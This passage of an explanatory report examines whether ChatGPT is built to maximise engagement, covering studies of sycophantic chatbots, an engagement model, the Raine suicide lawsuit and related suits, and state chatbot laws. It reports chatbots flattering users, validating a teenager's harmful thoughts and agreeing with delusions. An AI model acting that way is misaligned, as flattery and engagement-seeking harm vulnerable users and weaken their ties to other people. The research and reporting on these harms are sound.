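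About 84 percent of these people said they used ChatGPT most often for productivity, and only 3.2 percent of the conversations the researchers collected were about relationships or personal reflection. Zhao and colleagues think practical help from AI replaces small contacts with other people. In written comments, 7.7 percent of the two-week group said they had turned to people for something they would otherwise have asked an AI. Some asked relatives for recipes or developed ideas with colleagues.

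If that explanation is right, even the kind of use OpenAI says it wants can reduce people's contact with each other. Someone who gets a good recipe from ChatGPT in 20 seconds has good reason to come back, but they haven't called their mother to ask for one. Measures of time spent or satisfaction would not show that loss.

The trial is good evidence that stopping AI use reduced loneliness a little, but it compared using AI with not using it, rather than heavy use with moderate use. People who had spent more time with AI each day did not benefit more from stopping, which counts against the idea that every extra minute makes people lonelier. People with older ChatGPT accounts did benefit more.

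There are also reasons to be cautious about the size of the effect. Participants knew which group they were in, and those asked to stop for two weeks earned an $80 bonus for doing so, while those asked to stop for one day earned $5.71. About 86 percent of the two-week group completed the main trial's final survey, compared with 74 percent of the one-day group. The researchers also recruited only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which excluded those who valued it most, whether because it helped them or because they were attached to it.

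Longer studies follow people who choose their own level of use. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of the companion app Character.AI, then 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained use for companionship predicted lower well-being, and less contact with other people appeared to explain part of the link. But nearly two-thirds of the original group did not take the second survey, and people may turn to a companion app because their lives are getting worse.

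### Crises that reporters found

An effect that is small on average can still be severe for a few people. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported in the New York Times that nearly 50 people had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalized and three died. Some families have made similar claims in court.

Reporters learn of crises when someone contacts them, sues or posts in public, so they could have missed many times the 50 cases they found. Dividing 50 by the number of ChatGPT users would therefore not give the risk of a crisis.

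Some people who had a crisis while using ChatGPT would also have had one without it. If one person in 10,000 has a mental health crisis in any given week for reasons unrelated to chatbots, that would be 80,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, and some of them would be talking to it at the time. OpenAI's estimates of how many users show signs of psychosis have the same limitation, because they count people in distress whether or not ChatGPT harmed them.

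Individual cases are better evidence of how ChatGPT can fail than of whether heavy use harms people. If a transcript shows it agreeing with a delusion for weeks, OpenAI has a fault to fix, whether or not the delusion would have developed anyway. The hours the person spent in those conversations are harder to interpret, because they may have made the illness worse, or the illness may have led the person to use ChatGPT more.

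### People want to return to flattering advice

OpenAI treats users' approval and return visits as signs that ChatGPT has helped them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested how flattering advice from a chatbot affects both. They first found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did. They then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants.

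In the most realistic experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the chatbot either to side with the person or to disapprove of what they had done.

| Outcome | Flattering chatbot compared with disapproving one |
|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | 25% higher |
| Willingness to apologize or otherwise repair the conflict | 10% lower |
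| Rated quality of the answers | 9% higher |
| Stated likelihood of using it again for similar questions | 13% higher |

A company that judged the two chatbots by users' ratings and how likely users were to return would choose the one that made people less willing to make peace. That chatbot's answers would also score well in training that rewards user approval.

Being surer of oneself isn't always a mistake, and nobody knew who was at fault in these conflicts. The other two experiments addressed this by using imagined conflicts in which Reddit users had judged the person to be in the wrong. The effects were larger in these experiments, where willingness to repair the conflict fell by 21 and 28 percent. In letters to the other person, 75 percent of participants who had read a disapproving answer apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who had read a flattering one.

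Cheng and colleagues asked people whether they would use the chatbot again but did not check whether they did. They also did not test a neutral chatbot, so some of the difference may come from people disliking disapproval. In practice, users seemed to take neutral answers as mild agreement.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) did include a neutral chatbot, and followed people for longer. Its main experiment had 1,364 American participants. Those who got a chatbot were randomly assigned a flattering, neutral or challenging one, and discussed personal problems with it 12 times over three weeks.

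People with the flattering chatbot felt better after each conversation and found it more helpful than people with the neutral one did. But they were slightly less satisfied with their real social lives, rating them 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. They spent no less time with other people, and their general mood was no different. The researchers chose topics on which uncritical support could do damage, such as neglecting sleep or refusing to help someone, so the result doesn't extend to ordinary tasks such as working on a spreadsheet.

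In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three styles without labels. When asked which they most wanted to keep talking to, 54.6 percent chose the flattering one. Those who chose it were no more likely than the others to say their choice gave the most useful advice. Their main reasons were that it understood them best and was easy to talk to.

Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that letting users choose a chatbot's personality is unlikely to solve the problem, because many will choose a flattering one. OpenAI's warmth and style settings help users only if they choose what is good for them.

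### How use can rise while people lose out

People often do things they would rather not do, such as finishing a bowl of potato chips because it is in front of them. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models this problem mathematically for social media. In the model, each user has an impulsive side, which reacts to whatever they have just seen, and a considered side, which reflects what they want from the visit. The model treats the considered side's preferences as the user's real interests.

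Applied to a chatbot, it works like this. After each exchange, there is a chance *q* that the person still has something useful to gain from another one. There is also a chance *p* that the exchange tempts them straight into the next, whether they need it or not. A useful exchange is worth *v*, and the time it takes would be worth *W* if they spent it on something else. On average:

exchanges per visit = 1 ÷ (1 − q) + p ÷ (1 − p)

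net benefit per visit = (v − W) ÷ (1 − q) − pW ÷ (1 − p)

The first part of each formula covers exchanges the person is glad to have, and the second covers those they add on impulse after getting what they came for. Suppose a useful exchange is worth 2 points and the time it takes is worth 1.

| Version of the chatbot | q | p | Useful exchanges | Impulsive exchanges | Total | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
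| Original | 80% | 0% | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| More useful | 87.5% | 0% | 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| More tempting | 80% | 75% | 5 | 3 | 8 | 2 |

Both new versions raise use from five exchanges to eight. One leaves the person 3 points better off and the other 3 points worse off, but a company that measured only the length of visits could not tell them apart.

Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the company wants to benefit its users but can observe only what they do. OpenAI could therefore make this mistake even without pressure from ads or subscriptions.

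In the model, a person's considered side decides whether to visit. If the chatbot became so tempting that *p* reached 87.5 percent, each visit would add seven impulsive exchanges and leave the person 2 points worse off, so they would stop coming. If a company kept making its product more tempting, use would climb steadily and then collapse as people quit.

The model gives some support to OpenAI's preference for return visits over time spent, because people in it come back only if they expect to gain overall. But a person whose gain falls from 5 points a visit to 2 with the more tempting version still keeps returning, so the return rate would not reveal the loss. And if people open ChatGPT out of habit or because of a notification, impulse also drives the decision to visit, and they may keep coming back even when visiting leaves them worse off.

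## Lawsuits, regulators and laws on chatbot engagement

A court can order OpenAI to hand over documents and make its executives testify under oath, which could show why the company chose a particular design. Outside researchers can't find that out, though they can test how a flattering chatbot affects people. By 1 December 2026, OpenAI faced 33 coordinated lawsuits over harm that plaintiffs blame on ChatGPT, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Several plaintiffs allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to maximize engagement, but no court appears to have ruled on whether it did.

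### Raine v. OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 26 August 2025. Their 16-year-old son, Adam, had died by suicide that April after months of conversations with ChatGPT, which he had started using regularly for schoolwork. The Raines allege in their *First Amended Complaint*, which their lawyers at Edelson PC filed that October, that Adam's use grew from under an hour a day in December 2024 to nearly four hours by March 2025. They blame four design choices in GPT-4o.

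| Design choice | What the Raines allege |
|---|---|
| Memory, on by default | ChatGPT built a psychological profile of Adam and used it to keep him engaged |
| Human-like language | Expressions of empathy led him to treat a product as a confidant |
| Flattery | ChatGPT validated what he said, including his most harmful thoughts |
| Invitations to continue | When he raised suicide, ChatGPT offered to keep talking instead of ending the conversation |

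The Raines support the claim about flattery by quoting OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o had become "overly supportive but disingenuous." But that admission was about the April 2025 update, which OpenAI launched 13 days after Adam died. The previous version was also sycophantic, but it dated only from late March.

The family's most specific evidence that OpenAI put engagement before safety is the company's published rules for the model. OpenAI's 2022 guidelines listed self-harm among the subjects the model should refuse. In May 2024, five days before GPT-4o's launch, OpenAI replaced them with the Model Spec, which said the assistant "should not change or quit the conversation" when someone raised mental health. In February 2025, OpenAI left self-harm off the list of disallowed content and covered it in a section on taking extra care. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, told TIME (2025) that relaxing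 the safeguards was an "intentional decision" to "prioritize engagement."

These rules also have a less damning interpretation. The 2022 rule covered content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm, which doesn't clearly include a teenager saying he feels hopeless. The 2024 version instructed the model to encourage people to seek support and to provide crisis resources, and the 2025 version still prohibited encouraging or enabling self-harm. OpenAI may have thought that ending a conversation with someone in crisis would also do harm. The published text doesn't show whether anyone discussed engagement while writing it, though drafts and emails might.

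The Raines also argue that Adam's use rose sharply after the February change. But their comparisons start in December and January, so some of the increase may have come before the change. Publishing a new rule also does not by itself retrain a model.

Adam paid for Plus, so his extra messages earned OpenAI no additional subscription revenue. The Raines allege a broader motive, that OpenAI saw emotional reliance as a way to dominate the market. They note that its valuation rose from $86 billion to $300 billion in under a year, but investors had many other reasons to value the company more highly. Altman denied such a motive in October 2025, when he promised a friendlier ChatGPT and wrote that it would act like a friend only if the user wanted that, "not because we are usage-maxxing."

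### What the plaintiffs must prove

The Raines' main claims rely on product liability, the law on harm from defective goods. Under strict liability, they don't have to prove that OpenAI was careless, but they must persuade the court that ChatGPT counts as a product.

A case against the companion app Character.AI gave plaintiffs some encouragement. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of a mother's claims over her son's suicide proceed, treating the app as a product where the claims concerned its design. The ruling does not bind California's courts. Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided the case.

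| Claim | What the Raines must show | Do they need to prove an engagement motive? |
|---|---|---|
| Defective design | ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or its risks outweighed its benefits, and the design was a substantial factor in Adam's death | No |
| Failure to warn | OpenAI did not adequately warn of dangers that it knew about or could have known about, and this contributed to his death | No |
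| Negligence | OpenAI did not take reasonable care, and this contributed to his death | No |
| Punitive damages | OpenAI knew of the danger and consciously disregarded it | No, but it would help |

A jury could therefore find OpenAI liable without deciding whether the company wanted longer conversations. It could also find that OpenAI wanted them but did not cause Adam's death.

Motive became more important when the Raines amended their complaint. According to the family's lawyers, the amendment turned a case about reckless indifference into one about intentional misconduct, which could increase the damages. An internal document showing that OpenAI traded safety for usage would be powerful evidence of intentional misconduct.

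### OpenAI's defense

OpenAI responded on 25 November 2025 that Adam's death was a tragedy but that ChatGPT had not caused it. According to Carrier Management (2025), OpenAI said Adam had told ChatGPT that he had recurring suicidal thoughts for years before he used it, and that people he trusted had ignored his cries for help. OpenAI also said that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times.

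The referrals show that the safeguards often worked as designed, but they don't show whether ChatGPT's other answers undermined them. The Raines say that ChatGPT often gave no warning, and that OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm but never ended a conversation. They contrast this with requests for copyrighted books, which ChatGPT refuses outright.

The chat transcripts could settle part of this disagreement. OpenAI says in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the Raines quoted them selectively and that it gave the court the full transcripts under seal. It added in December that the Raines had chosen to keep only some of them sealed.

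According to TechSpot, OpenAI also blames Adam's "misuse" of ChatGPT, because its terms prohibit users from asking for advice about self-harm and tell them not to rely on the chatbot's answers. Edelson replied that Adam had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act." In California, misuse that a manufacturer could have foreseen is generally not a complete defense to strict liability. OpenAI would have difficulty arguing that it hadn't foreseen conversations about suicide, because it had written rules for them almost a year before Adam died.

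None of these defenses addresses whether engagement influenced ChatGPT's design. OpenAI can win on causation without answering that question.

### From one case to 33

On 6 November 2025, plaintiffs filed seven more suits against OpenAI in California. Axios' *OpenAI faces seven more suits over safety, mental health* (2025) reports that the plaintiffs accuse the company of rushing GPT-4o's release and limiting its safety testing. Four of the suits concern suicides or other deaths, including that of 23-year-old Zane Shamblin. McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025) uses his case to illustrate how plaintiffs apply product liability to AI.

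The other three come from people who survived. San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) lists one from Allan Brooks, whose chats Adler analyzed. Another plaintiff, Jacob Irwin, alleges in Tech Justice Law's *Amended Complaint* (2025) that ChatGPT brought on delusions that put him in psychiatric hospitals for 63 days. He calls the product "addictive, deceptive and sycophantic" by design.

In February 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy agreed to coordinate 12 cases and recommended San Francisco for future proceedings, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). He paused the cases until a trial judge took over. Coordination lets one judge decide shared questions, such as which OpenAI documents the plaintiffs may see.

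The number of cases has nearly tripled since then. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) alleges that OpenAI built GPT-4o "to keep users talking." Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits in October. One is from the father of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old with no history of mental health problems, according to his lawyers. If that is right, OpenAI would find it harder to argue, as it did against the Raines, that the danger predated the use of ChatGPT.

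A few law firms wrote many of the 33 complaints, and the complaints cite some of the same public statements by OpenAI, so they are not 33 independent pieces of evidence for the accusation about engagement. But each new case adds its own chat records, which could show whether ChatGPT behaved similarly with different people.

In *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), OpenAI asked people to reserve judgment until the facts emerged in court. Few have emerged so far, and no verdict, settlement or trial date in the coordinated cases appears to be public. According to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, the families are still finding out whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible. OpenAI failed to stop a related suit over a man who killed his mother and then himself, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT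 provoked murder-suicide*. Allowing a suit to continue isn't a finding that ChatGPT caused the deaths.

The coordinated cases do not seem to have made any internal OpenAI documents about engagement public either. However, a partly redacted strategy for ChatGPT for the first half of 2025 came out in the US government's antitrust suit against Google. In it, OpenAI listed not relying on ads as one of its advantages, because this left it free to choose what to build. Executives were therefore making Nick Turley's argument about good incentives privately before he made it in public. The document also makes the later move into advertising look more significant, since OpenAI had recognized that ads could limit its choices.

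### State and federal regulators

State governments have also begun to sue. Florida's attorney general filed a *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI and Altman on 1 June. On 14 October the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia announced separate suits. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the eight states' suits share lawyers and large passages of text, and that many of their claims resemble ones that Meta settled in August.

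State suits could test OpenAI's statements more directly than the families' suits can. States typically sue under consumer protection laws, which prohibit misleading the public and often don't require proof that a product caused a particular death. If a state obtained evidence that OpenAI had set targets for minutes per user, it could argue that the company's denial about time spent was deceptive.

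In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered OpenAI and six other companies, including Meta, Snap and Character.AI's owner, to explain how they "monetize user engagement." According to DLA Piper (2025), the questions cover subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising. The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* gave each company 45 days to respond.

The FTC issued the orders as part of a study, without accusing anyone of breaking the law. It does not appear to have published any findings. After sending similar orders to social media companies in December 2020, it took until September 2024 to report. If OpenAI met the deadline, it answered before it started showing ads, so its answers may not describe its current business.

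### Laws on companion chatbots

Several states have passed laws regulating companion chatbots. New York's law took effect in November 2025 and California's SB 243 in January 2026. Washington State's HB 2225, passed in 2026, takes effect in January 2027.

| Law | Chatbots covered | Required reminders in long conversations | Limits on manipulative design |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | Designed to simulate a lasting relationship by remembering the user, asking unprompted emotional questions and discussing personal matters | Every three hours, that the chatbot is not human | None |
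| California | Able to meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship | For known minors, every three hours, to take a break and that the chatbot is not human | None aimed at engagement |
| Washington | Similar to California's | Every three hours, or every hour for minors, that the chatbot is not human | Bans techniques that prolong a minor's emotional relationship with the chatbot |

California's law probably covers ChatGPT, since coverage depends on what a chatbot can do. ChatGPT remembers people, and some of them treat it as a friend. The law exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity, but people use ChatGPT for much more.

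New York's definition is narrower because it depends on what a system is designed to do, and it exempts systems designed and marketed mainly for research, technical help or efficiency. OpenAI could argue that ChatGPT qualifies for this exemption, though ChatGPT's memory and friendlier personalities weaken that argument.

New York and California also require companies to have a procedure for responding to suicidal users. New York's attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day from violators. In California, people injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

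The break reminders these laws require, like OpenAI's own, affect long sessions and leave the company free to pursue daily visits. In New York, the hypothetical Ben might get a reminder every Sunday, while Ana would never see one because her visits last only two minutes.

Companies and courts may also disagree about when a conversation is continuous. SB 243 refers only to "continuing" interactions, so a teenager who splits three hours between separate chats, as Common Sense Media's testers did, might not be entitled to a reminder.

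California considered going further. An early version of SB 243 would have required companies to take steps to stop companion chatbots from encouraging more use or giving rewards at unpredictable intervals, a technique slot machines use. Lawmakers removed this requirement before the bill passed. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a second bill, AB 1064, which would have barred companies from offering minors a companion chatbot that could foreseeably put engagement ahead of safety. He thought the bill might amount to a ban on minors using such tools.

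Washington's law comes closest to regulating engagement itself. For minors, it bans techniques including excessive praise meant to prolong use, prompts to return for emotional support, and expressions of loneliness or guilt when a user tries to leave. The law should still allow an alert about a homework deadline, but not a message telling a lonely teenager that the chatbot misses them. Cases about praise will be harder because a regulator would have to show that the praise was meant to prolong use, which could require evidence about how the company trained and tested the model.

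### What court documents could add

Emails from Mark Zuckerberg show how internal records can reveal what a company's targets measured and who set them. Zuckerberg told Congress in 2024 that Meta did not give its teams goals for the time people spent in its apps. At a trial in Los Angeles in February 2026, the plaintiff's lawyer showed jurors emails from 2014 and 2015 in which Zuckerberg set out aims to increase time spent by double-digit percentages. He replied that the company had since changed its approach, and the emails did not prove his 2024 statement false.

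For OpenAI, the equivalent would be the rest of Turley's October 2025 memo, or the test results that led staff to choose version HH in April 2025. Both are known mainly from reporters' unnamed sources. In court, lawyers could read the whole memo and ask Turley what it meant. They could also obtain records showing how much weight OpenAI gave user feedback in training.

Such documents might not become public. Judges often let companies keep trade secrets sealed, and a settlement could end the cases before a trial. The families' suits also focus largely on GPT-4o, and ChatGPT had no ads for most of that model's history. The states that sued in October 2026 have more reason to ask about current practice, including what OpenAI's managers now count as success.
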